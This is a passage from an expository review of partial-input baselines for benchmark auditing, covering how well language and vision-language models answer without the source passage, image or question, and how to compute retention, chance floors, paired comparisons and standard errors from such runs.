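Wei and colleagues concluded from the fall to 12% that the factual questions require the article. They may well be right, but random guessing would have scored 31%, so 12% is a poor estimate of how many answers the questions give away. Without the article, Qwen3-32B answered none of the factual questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 1.5%. Phi-4-mini, a small model, answered 40.8%, though it is unlikely to know more about tropical diseases than the other two.

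A better explanation is that the stronger models often gave no answer. The prompt allowed for questions with no correct option, so an empty answer was acceptable. When Wei and colleagues gave four models an unrelated article, 82–100% of the responses to the factual and conclusion questions were empty. Requiring an answer would have better tested how easily the questions could be guessed.

The inference questions are more informative because the models answered more of them. In a separate run, GPT-5-mini scored 50.2% with the right article, 47.7% with no article and 45.4% with an unrelated one, so the article made little difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash benefited much more, scoring 73.4% with the right article and 53.8% with none. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their tests whether the remaining accuracy comes from clues in the questions and options or from what the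 models know about epidemiology.

### Questions about a collection of documents

Some recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that work in several steps and use tools such as a search engine. In the benchmark from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, an agent has to find its answers in 800 PDF files, including government reports, court filings and restaurant menus. The question writers were told to make the questions answerable from the documents alone.

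Six models given only the questions got between 9.1% and 15.2% of them right, with an average of 11.2%. These scores are far lower than those on RACE, partly because most of the questions are not multiple choice. A model has to produce a particular name, date or amount, and random guessing is rarely correct.

Even so, GPT-5 correctly answered that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934, and correctly named the United States' Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction in 2014. There are two estimates of how much of the test set the models could answer from memory. Counting only correct answers to questions that did not offer a choice of two gives an average of 5.1%. Subtracting the expected number of lucky guesses from all the correct answers gives about 8%. The second figure is higher because the models answered more than half of the two-way questions correctly,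 even though they were prompted to choose randomly on yes/no questions.

### Four frontier models without images

Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images they were not given. They wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images, on subjects from X-rays to licence plates, and used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any doubt. On average, the models described visual details with no such caveat more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a nonexistent Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342". Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages.

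When prompts told the models to rely on the visual evidence, as image benchmarks often do, mirages became more frequent, and most models produced them 90–100% of the time. Because such models rarely refuse to answer, a blind test is easy to run on them, but a software fault that drops the images can also go unnoticed. An auditor should therefore check that the images reached the model in the full-input run.

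For their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models in late 2025. They used three general benchmarks (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three medical ones (VQA-RAD for radiology, MicroVQA for microscopy and MedXpertQA-MM for medicine in general). They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them.

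Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. These percentages are not corrected for chance, which matters most for VQA-RAD, because the version in this experiment has only yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

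Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. The percentages below come from those counts.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
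| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

The average share kept in this table is about 63%, somewhat lower than the headline figure. The counts also contradict the claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the improvement from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, the gain was also slightly larger than the score without images. The counts may come from a different run, but they suggest the claim is too strong.

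Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. But on RACE, the strongest model was also the most accurate without the source. Gemini 3 Pro may have used the images more, or it may have declined to answer more often when it had none.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues then repeated the blind test on GPT-5.1 but added to the prompt: "the image has been removed for this question. Take your best guess". Accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did better with the original prompt in 23, better with the new one in 5, and equally well with both in 2.

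Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When told that the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it behaves as if it had the image, it also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They acknowledge that this is a guess about the model's internal workings, and there are simpler explanations. The new prompt also asked GPT-5.1 to write down its reasons, and it came after an instruction to answer from the image, so the model received conflicting instructions. Comparing several wordings on several models would help settle the question.

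If the effect is general, earlier audits that told models to guess have underestimated how many questions models can answer without the source. Some benchmarks, including MicroVQA, were filtered with such prompts to remove questions that did not need the image, so they may still contain many. The RACE, QuALITY and document-collection results above also come from prompts that revealed that the source was missing. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for text, but an auditor can prompt models with and without revealing that the source is missing, and report both scores.

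Naming the benchmark in the prompt also made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The name contains no information about microscopy or medicine, so the model had presumably learned some of these datasets' questions or typical answer patterns during training. All the prompts in the main *Mirage* experiment named the benchmark, which probably raised the scores without images.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

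To look for artifacts that a prompted model would miss, Asadi and colleagues returned to the older method of training a baseline. They trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays from four American health systems. The model is very small by current standards, and they trained it on a single desktop machine.

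The model scored higher on the benchmark's private test questions than every frontier model in the comparison, all of which had the X-rays. It also beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its written explanations described findings in X-rays it could not see, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The comparison favored the small model because it had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, and the radiologists had not. The question-only network in *VQA* had the same advantage when it beat people who answered without the images. The result is therefore weak evidence about the skill of radiologists or the frontier models, but strong evidence about ReXVQA. A model can score higher than experts who look at the X-rays by using only the wording of the questions and options and how often each finding occurs.

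The model is unlikely to have memorized the test, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the test questions were private. With 3 billion parameters, it also has less medical knowledge than the much larger models it beat, so most of its advantage must have come from training on ReXVQA.

### Exam questions and template questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen configurations of openly available models on six medical image datasets, including MedXpertQA-MM and picture quizzes from two medical journals. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full input and 53.96% without the images, or 86% of the full-input accuracy. Removing the question text instead, while keeping the image and options, lowered the average more, to 43.84%.

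On these questions, the text contributed more than the image. Many of them describe a patient's history and symptoms, from which a doctor can often make a good diagnosis, so this is not necessarily a fault. But it makes the total score a poor measure of how well a model interprets medical images.

Wang and colleagues also trained a guesser on the questions and options without images, and it scored 53.75%. The prompted models did about as well without this training, although the two groups did not answer exactly the same questions. On ReXVQA, by contrast, the trained model was far ahead. The similar scores here suggest that general medical knowledge helps a lot on exam questions. Artifacts helped too, because a guesser that saw only the options and the name of the dataset beat chance on all six datasets.

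Wang and colleagues assembled a set of 1,000 questions, drawn from three of the datasets, that are harder to answer without the image. Models given only the text scored 5.21% on it. Random guessing would score around 20%, with about five options per question, so the low score probably results from selecting questions that models had got wrong without the image. Models that weren't used to select the questions may do better. Accuracy with the full input was only 26.59%, which makes it hard to show that a model can use the images.

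Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) report in *RadImageNet-VQA* that models scored at chance on their dataset when the scans were withheld. They started with CT and MRI scans that experts had already labelled, and used templates to generate questions about the body part, the disease or whether anything was abnormal. Nobody wrote the questions while looking at a scan, so details of the scan could not leak into the wording. The wrong options for a disease question came from the same part of the body, so a model could not eliminate them by anatomy.

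Without the scans, several models fell to about 25% on the four-option questions. They scored 2–10% on questions with no options, compared with 11.5–33% on two older radiology datasets. Many of the remaining correct answers came from choosing "no pathology seen", which is an option in every disease question and is correct whenever the scan is normal.

Butsanets and colleagues conclude that RadImageNet-VQA is free of linguistic shortcuts, but they tested this only by prompting existing models. ReXVQA's questions are also computer-generated, and the extent to which they reveal their answers became clear only when a text-only model was trained. The results without images for RadImageNet-VQA also leave out the yes/no questions. Since 71.9% of the test images show an abnormality, a model that learned to report one every time would get about 72% of the abnormality questions right without a scan.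 Only one of the twelve models they tested with the scans did better before further training. The dataset is evidently much harder to guess than its predecessors, but showing that it has no usable artifacts still requires a trained baseline.

### Separating knowledge, memory and artifacts

Knowledge, memory of the test and artifacts can all raise a blind score. An auditor can estimate how much each contributes by changing the questions, the source or the model so that at least one of these factors can no longer help.

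A model cannot have memorized test questions written after it was trained. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates about 2,000 four-option questions a day from news articles published in the previous 24 hours. On the questions from 22 March 2025, the largest open models scored 54–57% without the article and about 95% with it. The smallest models scored 27–31% without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

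The large models correctly answered more than half of the questions, which they could not have memorised because the questions did not exist when their training ended. Li and colleagues explain that many news stories continue for months, so a model may know the background. Some questions asked about old facts, such as the year in which Pope Francis had part of a lung removed. The language model that wrote the options may also have made some wrong ones easy to spot. The scores are similar to those on RACE, which shows that a blind accuracy above 50% on four-option questions is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

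A better way to detect memorisation is to compare old and new questions of the same kind. If a model does much better on the old ones without the source, it has probably seen them. Wei and colleagues did something similar for EpiQAL, using 96 articles published after the models' release. The models ranked in almost the same order as before, so memorisation probably didn't determine the ranking. It could still have raised every model's score, so the difference in blind accuracy between old and new questions would be more informative than the ranking.

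An auditor can also keep the source but alter a fact in it. For RACE's question about the first postage stamp, the auditor could change the story so that the stamp was made in America. A model that uses the story should change its answer. If it still chooses England, it is relying on general knowledge or on memory of the original question. Hermann and colleagues replaced names with arbitrary markers for a similar reason, to keep models from answering with what they already knew about those names.

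Fictional sources rule out memorized facts more fully, since a model cannot have stored facts about people and companies that the auditor has just invented. If the model still beats chance without the source, either the questions and options contain clues or the invented story follows familiar patterns. Fictional sources may also be the closest imitation of the real task for someone who wants a model to work from private documents.

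An auditor can measure artifacts by training a text-only model that is older than the benchmark, as Asadi and colleagues did for ReXVQA. The model's score before this training would show what it could already answer from knowledge and common sense, and any improvement afterward would come mainly from regularities in the dataset. A small model is useful because it starts with less knowledge.

Wang and colleagues tested individual artifacts more directly by editing them out. They found 306 questions in which the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options to remove the difference. The image, the question and the correct answer stayed the same. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited ones 2.87 points less often, as expected if length had been guiding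 their choices. However, longer and more detailed wrong answers may also be more convincing, so accuracy could have fallen partly because the questions became harder.

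## Working out how much of a score depends on the source

Blind accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. An auditor has to compare it with the model's accuracy on the complete questions and with a floor, the score a system could get without knowing anything relevant. The conclusion can depend on how the auditor combines these numbers.

### Difference, ratio and retention

The simplest summary is the difference between the two accuracies:

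difference = full − blind

The difference between a model's scores with and without the source is easy to understand, but it leaves out how well the model does without the source. A model that improves from 30% to 50% when it gets the passages has the same difference as one that improves from 70% to 90%, although the second could already answer most of the questions.

The raw ratio expresses blind accuracy as a share of full accuracy:

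raw ratio = blind / full

Asadi and colleagues used this ratio when they tested frontier models without images. Its weakness is that it includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scores 50% with the source and guesses at random without it has a ratio of 0.50. If it scored 90% with the source, the same guessing would give a ratio of 0.28.

Chance-corrected retention subtracts the score expected from guessing first:

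retention = (blind − chance) / (full − chance)

Retention is 0 when the model does no better than chance without the source, and 1 when the source adds nothing. However, it does not show how high the accuracies are. If chance is 25%, a model that scores 95% with the source and 60% without it has a retention of 0.5, and so does a model that scores 27% with it and 26% without it.

GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, show how the summaries compare. The model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly without the images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having options A to E, which would put chance at 20%. But the paper that introduced the benchmark, *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), gives 22.0% for random guessing, and some of its sample questions have only four options. Chance would be 22.0%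 if about 40% of the questions had four options and the rest had five.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 61.5 − 43.8 | 17.7 points |
| Raw ratio | 43.8 / 61.5 | 0.71 |
| Retention, chance at 20% | (43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) | 0.57 |
| Retention, chance at 22% | (43.8 − 22) / (61.5 − 22) | 0.55 |

The full score therefore consists of 22 points that guessing would earn, about 22 more that the model gets from the text, and about 18 that the images add. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) recommends separating the contributions of text and video in a similar way. On three widely used video benchmarks, its measure of what models can answer from text alone ranged from 14 to 22 points.

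Retention depends on both the model and the benchmark. Burgess and colleagues tested OpenAI's older o1 on MicroVQA, and it scored 52.8% with the images and 49.2% without them, a retention of 0.88. They argued that such results do not make the images unnecessary, because the models still got about half of the questions wrong. Experts examined 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and attributed half of them mainly to misreading the image. GPT-5.1's higher score with images supports this argument, since the better model evidently benefited more from them. The retention figures for o1 and GPT-5.1 are not strictly comparable, because Burgess and colleagues told their models to ignore any mention of an image and Asadi and colleagues did not.

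### Two benchmarks that look alike until the correction

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on seven benchmarks. These included BLINK, which tests visual perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

| | BLINK | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| With image | 49.3% | 46.5% |
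| Without image | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| Chance | 37.7% | 26.0% |
| Difference | 8.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Raw ratio | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Retention | 0.27 | 0.66 |

BLINK and MathVerse are similar in both the difference and the raw ratio, but they differ when scores are measured from chance. BLINK's questions have fewer options on average, so the model scored only about 12 points above chance with the images, and it lost most of that lead without them. On MathVerse it scored about 20 points above chance with the diagrams and 13 without, so most of its above-chance performance evidently came from the text.

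The result also depends on the answer format. On MathVerse questions without answer options, where Ye and colleagues set chance at zero, retention was 0.34. The model answered only 5.5% of those questions correctly even with the diagrams, so the retention score is based on very few correct answers.

### Why random guessing is often the wrong floor

When questions have different numbers of options, an auditor can correct for chance on each question separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of understanding audiovisual art, does this by scoring a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as −1 if the question has two options or −0.25 if it has five. Random guessing then averages zero whatever the mix of questions.

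The right floor is less obvious when a model has to write its answer but only a few answers are sensible. HallusionBench, for example, consists of yes/no questions about images. The model that Ye and colleagues audited scored 59.8% with the images and 47.5% without them. Retention is 0.79 if the auditor treats the answers as free text and sets the floor at zero, but −0.26 if the floor is 50%.

Random guessing also sets the floor too low when one answer is more common than the others. BoolQ pairs naturally occurring yes/no questions with passages that answer them. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that always answering "yes", the more common answer, scores 62%. Suppose a model scores 80% with the passages and 61% without them. Its retention is 0.37 if the floor is 50%, but slightly below zero if the floor is 62%.

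Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested four small open models from the OLMo family without the passages:

| Dataset | Scores without the passage | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36–61% | "yes", 62% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 52–56% | "unanswerable", 50% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2–6% | close to 0% |

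The best BoolQ score, 61.4%, is about what a program would get by always answering "yes", so it is no evidence that the model knew any of the answers, even though it is 11 points above random guessing. The other three models scored below 50%, probably because the prompt allowed them to reply "unanswerable", which is never correct on BoolQ.

Wu and colleagues used the same prompt for both versions of SQuAD, so the jump from under 6% to over 50% must come almost entirely from the unanswerable questions, which make up half of SQuAD 2.0's development set. A model that abstained on every unanswerable question and answered 5% of the rest correctly would score about 53%. Three of the models scored slightly higher. However, Wu and colleagues tested only questions whose passages Wikipedia editors had since revised, and the share of unanswerable questions may be higher in that sample. For the same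 reason, the 62% for BoolQ is only approximate for their sample.

If a model answered a question correctly without the passage, Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that it might already know the answer and left the question out of their main experiment. On BoolQ and SQuAD 2.0, this rule also removes many questions that a model got right by guessing or abstaining.

The floor can also be too high. The question-only network in *VQA* scored 50.39%, and the version with images scored 57.75%. Its retention is 0.87 if the floor is a random choice among the 1,000 possible answers, 0.74 if it is always answering "yes", and 0.64 if it is the most common answer for each type of question. The last floor is itself a simple question-only baseline, so subtracting its score removes some of the artifacts that the audit is meant to find. The best constant answer, here "yes", is a reasonable default because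 it ignores the question.

Refusals can push blind accuracy below any of these floors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found that 67.5% of GPT-5-nano's responses contained no readable answer without the images, compared with 10.3% with them. Retention would then be too low, and the images would seem more important than they are.

### Comparing the two runs question by question

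Accuracy with the source and accuracy without it are averages over the same questions, so an auditor can also check whether the model got the same ones right both times. Suppose two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions, getting 70 right with the source and 50 right without it.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the source | 48 | 35 |
| Right only with the source | 22 | 35 |
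| Right only without the source | 2 | 15 |
| Wrong both times | 28 | 15 |

The models have the same difference, ratio and retention. With the source, Model A still gets nearly all of its blind successes right, along with 22 more questions. Model B gets 15 of its 50 blind successes wrong once it has the source. Its two runs look unrelated, because it gets 35 questions right both times, exactly as many as we would expect by chance (70% of 50). Many of its blind successes were probably lucky guesses, although the source may also have misled it on some questions.

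*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of medical image questions, reports the two middle rows as rates of benefit and harm. Instead of leaving the image out, it substitutes a randomly chosen one. The difference in accuracy is the benefit rate minus the harm rate, so it may be small even when both rates are high.

Repeating the blind run helps identify lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark for intuitive visual reasoning, ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. For one question, about which side of a player the puck passed on, the model guessed correctly without the source but answered wrong on all three attempts with it. If that correct guess had come in the only blind run, the question would have seemed answerable without the source.

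The last row, questions the model gets wrong both times, also needs careful interpretation. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions meant to require the image. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. But all three models were wrong both times on 164 of these, so the images may have been necessary but the models couldn't use them. All three were right without the image on only 26.

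Some ties also occur by coincidence. To estimate how many, Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times, keeping the three models' results for each question together. This preserved every model's blind accuracy but broke the connection between the two runs. Ties still occurred on 17.0% of the questions on average, 3.2 percentage points less than in the real data. No shuffle produced as many ties as the real data.

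The excess was largest in mathematics and in science and technology, at about seven points each, and absent in coarse perception. Degtiarev and colleagues suggest that models can more often answer from knowledge instead of the image in the subjects with the largest excess, though they did not check individual questions. Leaving out one model at a time raised the share of ties to as much as 34.4%, while the excess stayed between 3.2 and 7.7 points. The excess is therefore better than the share of ties for comparing audits that used different models.

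### How precise the comparison is

The question-by-question table also supplies the sampling error of the difference. Let b be the number of questions the model got right only with the source, c the number it got right only without it, and n the total. Then:

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For model A, the difference is 20 points with a standard error of 4.5, so a 95% interval runs from about 11 to 29 points. For model B, the standard error is 6.8 and the interval runs from about 7 to 33. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 6.8 for both models and overstate the uncertainty for model A.

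Asadi and colleagues do not report how many MicroVQA questions GPT-5.1 got right both with and without the images, so the standard error of its 17.7-point difference can't be calculated exactly. It would be about 1.2 points if adding the images never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and about 2.2 points if the two runs were independent. With more than a thousand questions, the difference is clearly real in either case.

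Retention is usually less precise because it divides one uncertain number by another. Ye and colleagues estimated its error by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the benchmark, pairing each question's results with and without the image, and recalculating retention each time. The 95% interval was 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK, even with 1,901 questions, and 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the benchmarks.

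Retention is useless when full accuracy is close to the floor. InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% on a set of multiple-choice questions where chance was 26.8%, and its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance on the same set even with the images, which leaves its retention undefined. In such cases an auditor should report the accuracies and leave retention out.

### Whether the ranking of models changes

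High blind accuracy on a benchmark matters less for choosing between models if every model benefits equally, but on MicroVQA the models benefited unequally. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.1 with the images and lower without them, and its retention was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for GPT-5.1.

When Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of their three models had answered blind, the ranking changed on two of three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points but trailed it by about one point after the removal. On MedXpertQA-MM, two models that had been less than half a point apart swapped places.

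Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, found much less change among 27 models after removing 69% of the questions from a pool of 18 benchmarks, including those that models could often answer without the image. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models ranged from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones, so the large gaps between them were unlikely to close. Models with similar scores could still have swapped places, and buyers are often choosing between such models.

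### What a benchmark report should include

If a report gives only retention, readers cannot check the floor or recalculate retention with a different one. The table lists what they need, using GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA as an example.

| Item | GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA |
|---|---|
| Full accuracy | 61.5% |
| Blind accuracy | 43.8% (456 of 1,042) |
| Floor | 22.0%, from random guessing |
| Retention | 0.55 |
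| Prompt for the blind run | The same question as in the full run, with nothing to reveal that the image was missing |
| Ranking of models | Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5.1 third, both on all questions and on those no model answered blind |

The report should also give the score of the best constant answer, the share of refusals in each run and an interval for retention. If the benchmark's builders publish which questions each model got right in each run, others can calculate the interval and build the question-by-question table themselves.

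## What a high or low baseline score proves

A partial-input baseline can find patterns only in the part of the input it receives, so a low score does not prove that the benchmark has no artifacts. A high score shows that a model could reach that accuracy without the source, but models that are given the source may still use it.

### Artifacts that a baseline cannot see

Feng and colleagues showed that a dataset can be trivial even if a hypothesis-only model scores no better than chance on it. They started from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset that labels each hypothesis as entailment (true), contradiction (false) or neutral (open) given a premise. They made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" therefore appeared with the premises "Entailment", "Contradiction" and "Neutral".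 A hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance because it receives the same sentence with three conflicting labels, but a model that also receives the premise can find the answer there.

A premise-only baseline would expose this trick immediately, so Feng and colleagues designed one that neither baseline can detect. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the pair determine the label:

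| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so a single code word gives no information about the label. If the dataset contains only these nine pairs, both baselines score 33%, while a model given the whole input can memorise the pairs and score 100%.

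Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 88.28% with the full input and 70.10% with only the hypothesis. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. This 4.5-point gain is equivalent to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers often call the "hard" part of the dataset.

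In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicted entailment, but it correctly predicted contradiction when it was also given the word "camera". This may be because the most similar training examples have premises that describe children smiling at a camera and hypotheses that describe a child crying.

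Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person, but that is debatable in some cases. In another of their examples, the extra word "train" helps the model judge whether a boy is playing with toys, and it might help a person too. Some of the 15% may therefore be reasonable guesses from one word of the premise. But a model with the full input could make the same guesses without understanding the premise, and a hypothesis-only baseline would not reveal this.

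Words shared by the question and one sentence of the passage often point to the answer, as in the HotpotQA question about the Oberoi family's hotel company. Neither a question-only nor a passage-only baseline can detect this overlap. Feng and colleagues therefore cite Kaushik and Lipton's favourable verdict on SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a baseline's low score.

SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose builders selected incorrect answer options that could fool a set of simple models, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT then solved it easily with the full input. BERT may have been better at the task, but Feng and colleagues similarly warn that building a dataset this way may make it only hard enough to fool the models used as filters.

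A baseline can also miss artifacts in the part of the input that it does see. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and prompted models have reached up to 70% with the options alone. Prompting with the options alone works less well on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected to be cleaner. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so the subset selected to be cleaner was easier to guess. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the same model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training.

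### Models that could ignore the source but use it

A high score shows that the question contains clues to the answer, but a model trained on the full input may still learn to use the source. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if a teacher removes the relevant context, but may still learn to do the task properly when it is available.

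They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly. They then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, but kept the hypothesis the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally came with a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis becomes true.

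The edits changed the correct answer, so a model that ignored the premise would repeat its original answer and be wrong. Given the full input, RoBERTa correctly answered about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. It got about 75% on 300 examples from a related dataset, where the model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. A word-based model that also saw the full input scored only 16% and 24%, so the edits had not introduced obvious new clues in the vocabulary.

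RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but the artifacts may still have influenced it. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, but only 42% when a neutral example became an entailment. That figure comes from 50 examples, so its margin of error is about 14 points. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that RoBERTa overcame the artifacts in many cases but not all, which is more cautious than their title. They describe partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs", which can raise the suspicion that a model neglects the context but can't confirm it.

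The same caution applies to the retention scores of current models. GPT-5.1 may still have used the microscope images for the MicroVQA questions it could answer without them.

### How models answer from the options alone

Researchers have had a similar argument about multiple-choice benchmarks without passages, where the auditor withholds the question and shows only the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They gave each model some solved examples and then only the options. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. LLaMA-2 had the largest lead over that baseline, 33 points, with a score of 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote the wrong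 ones, so differences in style may reveal the answer.

To check for memorisation, Balepur and colleagues restored the question but made the options useless, for example by replacing all four with the correct answer. Only a model that remembered the right letter could then succeed, and the models hardly beat the baseline. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, but they could still have remembered the answers themselves.

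Without the question, the models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately as true or false than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compared the options. In another test, each model guessed the missing question and then answered its own guess. In 43 ARC cases, LLaMA-2 guessed a question that the options could answer and then chose the correct option. Its guess had the same meaning as the real question in 42% of these cases, but never did when it chose a wrong option.

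Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives more evidence of how they choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

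The models were prompted to use "any strategy necessary", which encouraged guessing. With a more standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC fell from 52.9% to 49.4%, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Adding "I don't know" as an option lowered the score to 48.5%, still far above chance.

Balepur and colleagues then read 180 reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model, and found five strategies:

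| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Choosing "need energy to survive" because it is true of all living things |
| Eliminating false options | Rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
| Finding a pattern | Noticing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | Supposing that it asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number |

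The researchers regard only the shallow cues as a clear problem, since the other strategies use knowledge or reasoning that the questions should test. On ARC, traces with shallow cues led to the correct answer less often than other traces. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted a correct answer.

When a trace included a guess at the question, the guess usually matched the real question if the model answered correctly. On ARC, the guesses matched for 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, and on MMLU for 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues see this as evidence that success without the question can come from real reasoning.

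However, the match rates do not show that guessing the question caused the success. One model was given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. It identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, then chose trees because questions about renewable resources seemed more common. If the real question had been about metals, the same procedure would have produced both a wrong answer and a wrong question. A model that picks the odd one out and then writes a question to fit it would therefore also show a high match rate for correct answers and a low one for wrong answers.

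There is also some doubt about whether the traces describe how the models reached their answers. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- The models usually chose the same option with and without written reasoning.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
- When the researchers altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one or inserting "banana", the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

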